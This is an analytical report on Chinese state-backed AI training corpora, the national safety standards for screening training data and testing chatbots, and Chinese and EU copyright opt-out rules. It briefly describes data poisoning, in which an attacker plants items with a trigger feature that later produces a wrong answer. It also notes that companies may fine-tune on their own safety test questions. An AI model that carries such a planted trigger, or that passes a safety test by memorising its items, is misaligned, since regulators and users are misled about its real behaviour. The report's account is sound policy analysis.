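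The best-documented series is Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. The first version came out three weeks before the association's corpus and held 104 gigabytes of text from websites in mainland China, published between 2001 and 2023. *CCI Data* (2023) describes the sources as "high-quality, trustworthy" and says the text was cleaned with keyword filters, a classifier for low-quality text and the removal of duplicates. Users had to register and fill in a questionnaire before their first download. The sample record on the page is a cheerful news report about Shenzhen companies whose products won praise and buyers at a Tokyo trade fair. Mainland news sites publish many reports of this kind, though one record cannot show what the rest of the corpus contains.

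The second version grew to 531 gigabytes, according to BAAI, and the third to about a terabyte. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *CCI3.0-HQ* that they made the third version from news, social media and blogs. They first excluded whole websites that were likely to carry unsafe content, using "safety standards" and lists of adult sites. This step removes harmless pages on blocked sites and keeps any unsafe pages on permitted ones.

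The team then selected the best 500 gigabytes. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model from the technology company Alibaba, scored 145,000 sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores and ran it over about 1.5 billion documents, because using the large model on all of them would have cost far too much. To test the selection, they trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Among those trained only on Chinese text, the model that used the selected set averaged 0.350 across ten benchmarks, a modest gain over 0.326 for the unselected third version. The benchmarks measure school knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether the selection changed a model's political answers.

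The fourth version, from June 2025, is far larger and has a much smaller share of Chinese text. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 35 terabytes, including 5.2 of Chinese web text and 22.5 of English web text from Nemotron-CC, a dataset from the American chipmaker Nvidia. (The paper sometimes gives the size as 35 trillion tokens, but the file sizes support terabytes.) The Chinese part combines more than ten existing collections. BAAI's *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation* lists several from Chinese institutions, along with the Chinese portions of international web datasets, and acknowledges 14 contributors of Chinese data, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. Their contributions do not show that these companies trained their own models on the finished corpus.

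Liu and colleagues used a sensitive-word filter to remove segments of the Chinese text containing "inappropriate vocabulary". A filter of this kind can't distinguish an insult from an article criticising it, so it removes both. The researchers also trained their quality classifiers on scores from two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It would be worth testing whether those models tend to mark down unusual political writing, because if they do, the classifiers could pass the tendency on to every model trained on the corpus.

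Anyone who agrees to share contact details can download the fourth version, except for the English web text, for which BAAI releases only metadata and its own quality scores because of licence terms. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen, lets researchers use its 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text only on its own computing platform.

### The AoCang scientific corpus

In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched AoCang, a corpus that the academy's National Science Library built with nearly 100 research institutions. According to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026), AoCang brings together 150 million research papers, 120 million patents, 5 million scientific books and more than 320 petabytes of scientific data. The project aims to integrate only 68 petabytes of research data in its first phase, so the larger figure probably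 describes the holdings AoCang can draw on.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' AoCang corpus covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, astronomy and other fields in one national database and seven specialised ones (Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Releases sci-tech Corpus AoCang* (2026)). Its builders clean, organise and enrich the material so that models can follow the relations between scientific concepts. Qu Jiansheng, director of the academy's library, expects the corpus to fill gaps in models' knowledge and correct errors in their logic. Access terms are still unsettled, but Qu said the academy was exploring ways to combine public access with paid services.

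AoCang is publicly linked to well-known models, a link missing from the record of the data exchanges. China Daily reports that the corpus improved the reasoning of ScienceOne, the academy's model, in early tests. The corpus is also "being integrated" into ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and a medical model from Ant Group. Integration may mean training, but it could equally mean that a chatbot looks up papers while answering a question, which would leave its parameters unchanged. The report does not specify which, so the evidence of training is firmer for ScienceOne.

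### Pretraining or fine-tuning

Most of the official and state-backed text corpora are small compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The shares below are approximate and assume four bytes per token.

| Corpus | Size | Equivalent share of DeepSeek-V3's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Security Association, first batch | 50 billion tokens | 0.3 percent |
| CCI 1.0 | 104 gigabytes | 0.2 percent |
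| CCI 2.0 | 531 gigabytes | 0.9 percent |
| CCI 3.0 | about 1 terabyte | 1.7 percent |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Chinese text | 1.1 terabytes | 1.9 percent |
| CCI 4.0, Chinese web text only | 5.2 terabytes | 9 percent |

DeepSeek trained its first language model on about 2 trillion tokens, its second on 8.1 trillion and its third on 14.8 trillion. If training corpora have kept growing since 2024, these shares are smaller for the newest models.

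A dataset's share of the whole corpus can understate its influence on a model's Chinese answers, though, because those probably depend more on the Chinese text. Suppose 15 percent of a 14.8-trillion-token corpus is Chinese, the same proportion as in CCI 4.0. The association's 50 billion tokens would then equal about 2 percent of the Chinese text, and the Chinese part of CCI 4.0 would equal more than half. A developer can also increase a small corpus's influence by repeating it several times or saving it for the last phase of pretraining. On a subject that few other pages discuss, even a small collection might supply most of the training text.

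CCI 4.0 is thus large enough to matter in pretraining, but it mostly repackages text that a big developer could already have collected, so it would add little new text. It would influence a model mainly through what its filters removed, and only if the developer used it in place of a broader crawl. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* that leading Chinese models such as Qwen2 and DeepSeek rely mostly on proprietary data. Smaller developers have fewer alternatives. Yu and colleagues took 14.8 percent of their own open set of 420 billion tokens from CCI 3.0. They had also trained a model with about 2 billion parameters on an earlier set that took 5.6 percent of its text from CCI 2.0. An official institute's filtering choices can therefore affect models whose builders never dealt with the institute.

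AoCang may be the only official collection that could add much new text. If a paper or patent averages 10,000 tokens and a book 100,000, its holdings come to about 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's corpus. This assumes that the holdings are full texts and that the academy has the right to supply them to companies. Training on these texts could noticeably improve a model's knowledge of chemistry, but would probably have much less effect on its account of the Communist Party.

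The Decoder considered the association's corpus too small to train a capable model, but suggested that developers could include it in a larger mix or use it to align a model with official views. It would be large enough for fine-tuning, since the conversation set that Yu and colleagues made for that purpose has only about 70,000 examples. But a basic corpus consists of documents, which somebody would have to convert into questions and answers.

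Converting documents into questions and answers is no longer difficult. For CCI 4.0, Liu and colleagues had a Qwen model divide documents into segments, summarise each one, reconstruct the line of thought and write the question that the document answers. This produced more than 400 billion tokens for pretraining, mainly to teach reasoning. The same method could turn a collection of official commentaries into thousands of example answers. Li, Feng and Huang want more corpora that express Chinese values, because they fear that models trained on English text will favour Western values. Fine-tuning on a few thousand well-chosen answers might well serve that aim better than pretraining on another terabyte of news.

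### Public data supply in other countries

Other governments also prepare public data for AI. The European Union is building Common European Data Spaces for fields such as manufacturing, transport and health. According to Li, Feng and Huang, the EU prefers to connect data where it is already stored instead of moving it to one place, which resembles China's "physically distributed" design. The United States has long published government data on Data.gov, and its Commerce Department issued guidance in January 2025 on preparing open data for generative AI. South Korea plans to release public data in forms that suit AI training.

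China's standards differ most clearly from those elsewhere in how they define quality. Zheng and Yang describe the frameworks for "AI-ready" data from the US Commerce Department, the South Korean government, the World Bank and Britain's Open Data Institute as concerned with preparation, quality control and good documentation. China's standards cover these too, but also treat the "correct" viewpoint as part of quality.

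Governments elsewhere are also less important as suppliers of general text. Much of the shared text for language models comes from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Chinese developers use it too. Li, Feng and Huang name Tencent's WeLM as one model that used it, and the English web pages that make up about two-thirds of CCI 4.0 originally came from it.

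## Screening and documenting a corpus for a Chinese AI service

A developer in China might license recordings through an exchange, download an official text collection and crawl the rest of its data from the web. Before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to screen all of this material and document its sources. The Interim Measures set only general duties for training data. The thresholds and sample sizes are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654) in force since 1 November 2025.

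The 2025 standard builds on a technical document with the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Many of the companies that must meet the standard helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek, along with state institutes and a research arm of the police ministry. Large developers can therefore probably meet its thresholds.

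A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers training data in more detail and took effect on the same day as GB/T 45654. CSET has translated a March 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), which differs from the final text in several places.

### The 31 risks

An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 "safety risks" in five groups.

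| Group | Risks | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion; endangering national security or harming the national image; separatism; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence or pornography; false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
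| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation or honour; breaches of privacy or of rights over personal information; other violations |
| Failures in specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not grossly wrong but does not help the user |

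The 29 risks in the first four groups define the "illegal and unhealthy information" that developers must keep out of a corpus. The last two risks concern services with higher safety needs, such as medical information or psychological counselling. The list has no separate entry for help with making weapons or malware, an omission that matters more for safety oversight than for censorship.

The eight risks under socialist core values closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Companies in many countries would filter out some of the same material, such as pornography and terrorist propaganda. The entry on national image is more distinctive because it also covers true statements, while false ones have their own entry. An accurate report of a mining disaster could count if a reviewer thought it made China look bad. CSET's introduction to the draft describes this kind of safety as including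 censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

Four of the 29 entries are catch-alls for "other" content. The standard has no worked examples or borderline cases, and each company writes its own criteria for recognising the risks in a model's answers. Two companies could classify the same page differently and both truthfully report a clean corpus.

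### Sampling each source

Under GB/T 45654, a source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. The developer takes a random sample from each source before collecting from it, and must not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy. After collection, the developer samples the data again and must not train on data from any source above 5 percent. The second check can catch changes to a website since the first check, or problems in sections that a crawler copied but the first sample missed.

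The standard does not set a sample size for these checks, and the size makes a large difference. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a news portal and reviewers flag 42 of them. The rate is 4.2 percent, so the portal passes. But a different thousand pages would have given a slightly different count. Statisticians estimate this uncertainty with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of flagged pages and n is the number of pages in the sample:

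√(0.042 × 0.958 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, here from about 3.0 to 5.4 percent. The portal has passed, but its true rate could be above the 5 percent limit. If reviewers kept flagging 4.2 percent of pages, the developer would have to sample about 2,400 to bring the whole interval below the limit.

A sample of 100 pages is much less reliable. If 8 percent of a site's pages are bad, the site will still pass about 18 percent of the time, because the sample will contain five or fewer bad pages. If the company checks a separate sample of 100 after collection, the chance of the site passing both checks falls to about 3 percent. An outside assessor would find it hard to spot the error, because the assessor reviews at least 10 percent of the company's sampling records rather than repeating the sampling.

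Like the exclusion of whole websites from CCI 3.0, this rule discards a failed site's acceptable pages too. A history website with prohibited material on 8 percent of its pages would fail, but a huge portal containing the same pages could pass, because its thousands of sports and weather reports would lower the percentage. The rule therefore favours large general sites over small specialist ones, and it probably removes more discussion of sensitive subjects than page-by-page filtering would.

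### Mixing domestic and foreign data

GB/T 45654 requires several sources for each language and each type of data. A developer that needs foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither this standard nor its companion, GB/T 45652, gives a ratio, although the final version of GB/T 45652 requires the mixing to happen within each training batch. An assessor would have to decide whether a corpus like CCI 4.0, which has more than four times as much English web text as Chinese, has a reasonable mix.

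The companion standard also requires every source to supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type. If each website counted as a source, a corpus could draw its Chinese text from at most 100 websites, which would rule out an ordinary web crawl. The rule makes more sense if "source" here means a broad class of supplier, such as websites, other organisations or users. The examples in the standard support that reading but do not confirm it.

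The 2024 document had a stricter rule on foreign content, barring developers from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, regulations and policy documents. An earlier draft had mentioned only laws, and Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes the addition of policies as a more ambiguous test. The 2025 standard omits the ban, so on its wording alone a developer could use a blocked foreign site that passed the 5 percent test, although other laws may still prevent this.

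### Filtering the whole corpus

Passing the source checks does not clear the individual pages. The developer must filter all its training data before use, with keywords, classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), manual spot checks or other methods. The assessment then tests what remains, separately for text, images, audio and video:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be clean.
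- Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent must be clean.

The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries and a weekly update. It must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 7,500. The library does not have to cover commercial violations or breaches of privacy, which are hard to recognise from single words. Weekly updates let a company respond quickly to a new nickname for a politician, but a model that has finished training will already have learned from any pages that used it.

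Suppose the news portal in the sampling example has a true bad-page rate of 4.2 percent and the developer collects 100,000 pages from it. The filter catches 80 percent of the bad pages and wrongly removes 5 percent of the acceptable ones.

| | Bad pages | Acceptable pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 4,200 | 95,800 | 100,000 |
| Removed | 3,360 | 4,790 | 8,150 |
| Kept | 840 | 91,010 | 91,850 |

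About 0.9 percent of the remaining pages are bad, well within both limits. But about 59 percent of the pages the filter removed were acceptable. The filter wrongly removes only a small share of acceptable pages, but there are nearly 23 times as many acceptable pages as bad ones.

These errors would probably be concentrated in certain subjects. A keyword filter is unlikely to remove a recipe, but it may well remove a court judgment in a subversion case. If all 4,790 wrongly removed pages came from 10,000 acceptable pages on sensitive subjects, the filter would remove nearly half of the permitted discussion of those subjects. The assessment would not reveal this, because it tests only what the developer keeps. A company worried about approval therefore has good reason to filter too much, and its main reason not to is that doing so could make its model worse.

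The software check has another weakness. GB/T 45654 describes using classifiers both to filter the data and to assess it, and does not require a different classifier for each. A company that checked its corpus with the same filter it had used to clean it would find almost no bad pages, however many the filter had missed. The manual check is better evidence because people can notice bad pages that the software missed.

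A manual sample of 4,000 items gives a good estimate of the overall rate of flagged material, even for a very large corpus. If reviewers flag 160 items, the most the standard allows, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.4 to 4.6 percent. But the sample is little use for finding rare material. At 1,000 tokens per document, a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V3's would have 14.8 billion documents. If one in 100,000 repeated a particular forbidden claim, the corpus would contain 148,000 copies, and a sample of 4,000 would most likely include none. A model might learn the claim from that many copies, even though the corpus passed easily.

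Personal information has a stricter test. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items and checks whether any contain personal information. Every item that does must have the person's consent or some other legal basis, without exception. Web pages often contain names, and a developer can hardly ask everyone named for consent. Most developers probably have to rely on the provision in Chinese privacy law that allows reasonable use of information already lawfully made public.

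### Recording where the data came from

GB/T 45654 sets different record-keeping rules for four kinds of data.

| Kind of data | What the developer must have | What an assessor samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Compliance with the licence, or written authorisation | At least 10 percent of the datasets |
| Data it collected itself | Collection records, such as the time and source | At least 1,000 items |
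| Purchased data, or data from a partner | A valid contract; the supplier's commitments on origin, quality and safety, with evidence; a record that the developer reviewed them | At least 10 percent of the transactions |
| Users' input | A record of the user's authorisation | At least 10 percent of the data, or 1,000 items |

The developer must not use purchased data if the supplier can't provide these commitments and the evidence for them. This gives the data exchanges a selling point, because a sale there already comes with a contract and usually a lawyer's opinion. But a private seller can supply the same documents, and the standard gives no special weight to those from an exchange.

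Some open datasets contain only web addresses, so the developer has to download the pages or images themselves. The standard treats this material as the developer's own collection, so a licence for the list is not enough. The developer needs collection records for every item and must leave out material whose owners have forbidden copying. Assessors check a further 100 self-collected items for such prohibitions.

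The developer must give users a way to stop their input from being used for training. If the control is a menu option, it should be no more than four clicks from the main screen. According to Geopolitechs, a stricter draft rule would have required companies to get users' agreement in advance, but the 2024 document had already replaced it with an easy way to opt out. The standard still requires authorisation records, and a company might try to meet that requirement through its terms of service.

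All these records are for the company and its assessors. The 2024 document recommended that providers publish a summary of the parts of their corpora that involve intellectual property and answer questions from outsiders about how they used them. The 2025 standard leaves out both, so outsiders have even less chance of learning what is in a Chinese corpus.

### Attaching records to individual items

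An engineer who wants to trace a suspicious sentence to its source needs metadata, which is information attached to each item of data, because a contract on file does not show where that sentence came from. The 2024 draft of GB/T 45652 would have required metadata for every sample in a corpus. The final text drops the word "all" and describes what the metadata must contain when a developer adds it. But assessors still sample at least 1,000 items from each type of source, up from 100 in the draft, and fail the company if the metadata is missing, so the duty is much the same.

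| Origin of the item | Information in the final GB/T 45652 |
|---|---|
| Website | Address of the item or of the page it came from |
| Another organisation's or person's dataset | Names of the dataset and the organisation |
| User of the service | Name of the service and an identifier for the user |
| Generative AI service | Provider, version, time obtained and an identifier for the data |

The draft required only the version and the time for machine-generated data. Adding the provider's name is useful because AI companies often fine-tune a model on a stronger competitor's answers, a method called distillation. An inspector could use these records to see whether a Chinese company had copied an American chatbot's answers, which may carry its political views.

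In both the draft and the final text, however, the rule on machine-generated data is in the section on fine-tuning. The section on pretraining has no equivalent, although developers also use synthetic text in pretraining. CCI 4.0, for instance, includes more than 400 billion tokens that a Qwen model helped to write. Under the ordinary rules, a developer that obtained this text from someone else would have to record the name of the dataset but not the model that helped to write it.

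The final text also requires developers to keep training batches apart and label them, so that someone can trace a problem to a particular batch. If a chatbot started giving the wrong date for a battle, engineers could use the batch labels and web addresses to find the pages with the error and remove them before the next training run. The records would be less helpful in tracing an opinion, which may come from thousands of pages that each contributed a little. A web address also would not show whether a newspaper wrote a report itself or received it from a propaganda office.

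GB/T 45652 recommends checks for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful items in a corpus. An attacker might add many wrongly labelled examples to weaken a model overall, or a few with a special feature that later triggers a wrong answer. The standard requires an assessment of the data's truthfulness but does not describe how to carry one out. It also requires a check of machine-generated data for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

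The user identifier lets a company find and delete a person's conversations, but it also ties those conversations to the person for as long as the record exists. The standard recommends removing identifying details from personal information and storing the key to them separately. That reduces the risk from a leak, but the company can still use the key to reconnect the information to the person.

### Managing the people who label data

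People who label data or write sample answers can affect a chatbot more directly than people who filter web pages, because their work goes into fine-tuning. GB/T 45654 requires companies to train these annotators in the law, the labelling rules and how to recognise safety risks. Annotators must pass a test before they start work and retake it periodically. The same person can't both label and review data on any one task.

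The standard has separate rules for two kinds of labelling. Functional labelling teaches a model to perform a task, such as summarising a contract. Reviewers sample every batch, send it back if they find inaccuracies, and discard it if they find illegal or unhealthy information. Safety labelling teaches a model how to handle risky requests, and a reviewer must approve every item, such as an example of how to answer a question about separatism, before a company can use it. The rules for pretraining data are looser, and a company can use a corpus in which 4 percent of pages are bad.

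The 2024 document required that labelling rules cover all 31 risks and that annotators have enough time to do each task properly. The 2025 standard only recommends covering all the risks and does not mention time. A rushed reviewer could approve every item without reading it carefully, and the records would still look complete.

### Testing the finished model

The company tests the model with three banks of questions that it writes itself and updates at least monthly:

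- At least 2,000 questions test whether the model's answers are safe. There must be at least 50 for each risk in the core-values and discrimination groups, and at least 20 for each of the others. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, software checks the answers to at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent must be clean in each check.
- At least 500 questions are ones that the model must refuse. On a sample of at least 300, it must refuse at least 95 percent.
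- At least 500 questions are ones that it must answer. On a sample of at least 300, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The questions that a model must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A general-purpose chatbot therefore can't pass by refusing every question about Chinese politics or history. It has to answer many of them while avoiding all 31 risks, which gives developers a reason to teach it acceptable answers. The developer of a specialised model, such as a medical chatbot, can leave subjects like political history out of the questions the model must answer, but then has to include them among the questions it must refuse.

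The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to produce illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer everything else. The company decides which particular questions go in each bank. A question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests could plausibly go in either, or in neither, so a high score partly reflects which questions the company chose. A company could also fine-tune the model on its own test questions, which the standard allows and even suggests as a way to improve safety.

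The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's raw output, before other software processes it. A model whose raw answers fail the test would still fail even if an output filter blocked every bad answer. The rules can therefore affect open-weight models too, if a company releases the same parameters it tested for its public service.

### Filing with the regulator

The company then has to file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This duty covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include most general chatbots. Xie and Zhao of the law firm Han Kun explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) that the company must also file the service's algorithm under older rules, in addition to the security assessment.

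The Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a research model or an office tool needs no filing, and neither does a chatbot that a Chinese company offers only abroad. A developer can also pretrain a model on an unscreened corpus for research, and the screening rules would apply only if it later used that model in a public product.

An application that only calls a filed model through an API can use an easier route called registration, so a company can offer a chatbot without assembling a corpus. The regulator's provincial office handles registration, and the applicant does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

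A guide from the Guangzhou government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out what a filing contains. The company describes its training data, algorithm and content review methods. It submits its safety assessment report, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, user agreement and privacy policy. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off, so officials can see both what the model itself produces and what the public would get.

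The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again. If it passes, the national regulator reviews the documents again and carries out another technical assessment. Successful applicants receive a filing number. The guide lists information about the training data but not the data itself, so officials seem to judge a corpus mostly from the company's description, though they can test the model's answers directly.

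The assessment report is largely the company's own work. Under the 2024 document, the company could carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it did the work itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legality check had to sign the report. A company that had not met a provision had to use the report to give its reasons and its plan to comply, or to show that another method was just as safe. The overall conclusion would then be that the service "partially" met the requirements. The document does not specify whether the regulator would approve such a service.

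The number of approved services has risen quickly. The table's 2024 totals are calculated from the yearly and cumulative figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
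| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator approved 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Some were for new kinds of product, such as AI services that run on a phone. About 30 percent of filed models were in Beijing in January 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026)). The city gives companies individual guidance on their applications, and officials said this had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

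Chinese developers have not necessarily assembled 1,245 separate corpora, since one company can file several services and many companies fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained. In 2024 TC260 required services built on another company's model to use one already filed with the authorities. Geopolitechs called this a "big deal" for Chinese start-ups that relied on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The 2025 standard omits the requirement, but institutions still pay attention to it. On a 2026 form for registering its own model projects, Peking University asks whether the underlying model is Chinese or foreign and whether it has a filing number.

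### How much force the rules have

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies have no direct legal duty to follow. The 2024 document had an even lower status because it was not a national standard. But Geopolitechs groups it with documents that a regulator backs and companies widely obey, rather than those in which an industry promotes good practice. It was then the only detailed official guide to the security assessment that the Interim Measures require. The 2025 standard now serves that purpose, and its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses.

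Some of the numbers are more authoritative than others. The 5 percent limit for sources and the 90 percent requirement for answers are in the main text of GB/T 45654. The size of the keyword library, the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The 96 and 98 percent requirements for training data are in the same appendix, but also in the main text of GB/T 45652, as part of its method for evaluating a corpus. A company that missed the keyword target would therefore have a better defense than one that trained on a source with 10 percent prohibited content.

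CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Their doubt seems well founded for the corpus rules. A company can tell inspectors that it sampled thousands of sources, but officials would need a lot of time and technical skill to check whether it did so carefully. The regulator announces the number of approvals but not how many applications failed or why, so the public cannot tell how often a poor corpus prevents a launch.

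The rules on answers are easier to enforce. Officials can test a chatbot with their own questions before approving it, and anyone can complain about it afterwards. Operating without approval also carries a commercial risk. In July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, citing licensing requirements under earlier rules (Xie and Zhao). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). It is unclear from that total how many cases, if any, concerned training data.

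A developer that cares mainly about approval would therefore put most of its effort into fine-tuning and output filters, where failures are visible, and less into cleaning billions of old web pages. It would still have some reason to screen the corpus, because a model trained on less prohibited material may need less correction later. Approved products also keep changing, and GB/T 45654 requires companies to carry out a new safety assessment themselves after an important update. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, although companies update their chatbots far more often.

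## Respecting copyright opt-outs in China and the European Union

A website can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a text file that lists which automated programs may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, but China and the European Union have both given it some legal weight in AI training. Under China's safety standard for chatbots, developers are not to collect what a site has closed off, whether or not copyright protects it. EU law lets developers copy copyrighted works for training unless the rights holder has objected, and robots.txt is one way to object.

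### The Chinese rule on collection

GB/T 45654, the standard behind the 5 percent limit on bad sources, also bars developers from collecting data that others have "expressly declared" off limits. Its examples, in CSET's translation, are web pages closed off by robots.txt or other technical means, and personal information that someone has refused to let the developer collect. The rule applies whether or not the data is protected by copyright.

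It is less clear which developers an opt-out covers. A robots.txt file can block every crawler or only those it names. On a literal reading, a newspaper that blocks only OpenAI's crawler has not refused a Chinese company whose crawler it has never heard of, which gives little-known developers an advantage over famous ones.

The standard has separate rules on intellectual property. A developer must have a written policy, a named person in charge and a channel for complaints. It must also not infringe other people's rights, so it needs permission to use a copyrighted work only if copyright law requires it. This is narrower than the rule described in CSET's introduction, which keeps out copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission.

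Under the standard's consent rule, sensitive personal information such as medical records needs separate consent. Developers can instead rely on the privacy law's allowance for public information, but only until the person expressly refuses. Individuals can therefore opt out, though few can know that a corpus contains their name.

### Chinese copyright law and the Ultraman cases

China's Copyright Law has no specific exception for AI training. Article 24 lists the uses that need no permission, including private study, quotation and copying in small quantities for teaching or research. None of these clearly covers copying millions of works to build a commercial chatbot. Under the same article, a permitted use must not interfere with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the rights holder.

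The best-known court decisions concern Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against the operator of a website whose image generator drew recognisable Ultraman pictures on request. It ordered the operator to prevent such pictures and pay 10,000 yuan. The Chinese licensee had also asked the court to have Ultraman images removed from the training data, but the court refused because the operator used another company's model and had not trained it. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

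In a second case, closer to the question, users of an AI platform had uploaded Ultraman pictures and used them to train a small add-on that enables an image model to draw the character. The Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable for helping its users infringe and awarded 30,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision in December 2024. The courts favoured treating training more leniently than what a service produces. Under the appeal court's reasoning, training may be a permitted use if the developer does not aim to reproduce a work's original expression and does not harm its normal exploitation.

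The Hangzhou ruling is encouraging for developers, but it addressed a platform's responsibility for its users, not a general-purpose model. Courts elsewhere in China do not have to follow it.

Publishers can also turn to rules on data. Since October 2025 the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden companies to take a competitor's data by bypassing its technical controls. The July 2026 guidelines on registering data rights similarly exclude data that a crawler obtained by bypassing "effective" technical protections. A robots.txt file is hardly an effective protection, since it doesn't block crawlers. A company might therefore be able to register data that it should not collect under the chatbot standard, unless the registrar decides that ignoring the file harmed the site's lawful interests.

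### The European exception and how to opt out of it

An exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market allows anyone, including a company, to copy works for text and data mining. The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the rights holder must not have expressly reserved its use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. A separate exception for research organisations, in Article 3, has no opt-out.

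Legislators adopted the directive three years before ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued ever since over whether it covers generative models. The fullest official answer came in November 2026 from Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* concludes that training involves copying protected works, but that the exception passes the three-step test. Under this rule of international copyright law, exceptions must cover special cases, not interfere with normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm rights holders. Article 24 of the Chinese law contains the last two steps, so the Hangzhou court and Szpunar considered partly the same question.

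According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a German trade article on Szpunar's opinion, lawful access rules out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and getting around technical barriers. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out, along with Google-Extended, the name a site can put in that file to refuse the use of its content to train Google's Gemini models. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use might be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

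In 2021 the non-profit LAION downloaded a photographer's picture while building an image dataset, although the photo agency's terms forbade automated copying in plain English. The photographer sued, and in December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled for LAION, partly because software in 2021 could not be expected to read the terms. That reasoning depends on the technology available when the copying took place. Language models can now read terms of use easily, so a developer crawling today would have a much weaker excuse.

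### The AI Act's copyright duties

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright policy requirement applies wherever a model was trained, so it would cover a Chinese model offered to European customers. The duties took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

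In the Commission's template for the summary, companies fill in the size of their training data and its main sources: public datasets, licensed data, crawled pages, user data and synthetic text. For crawled pages, a company names its crawlers and lists the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of text it took. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

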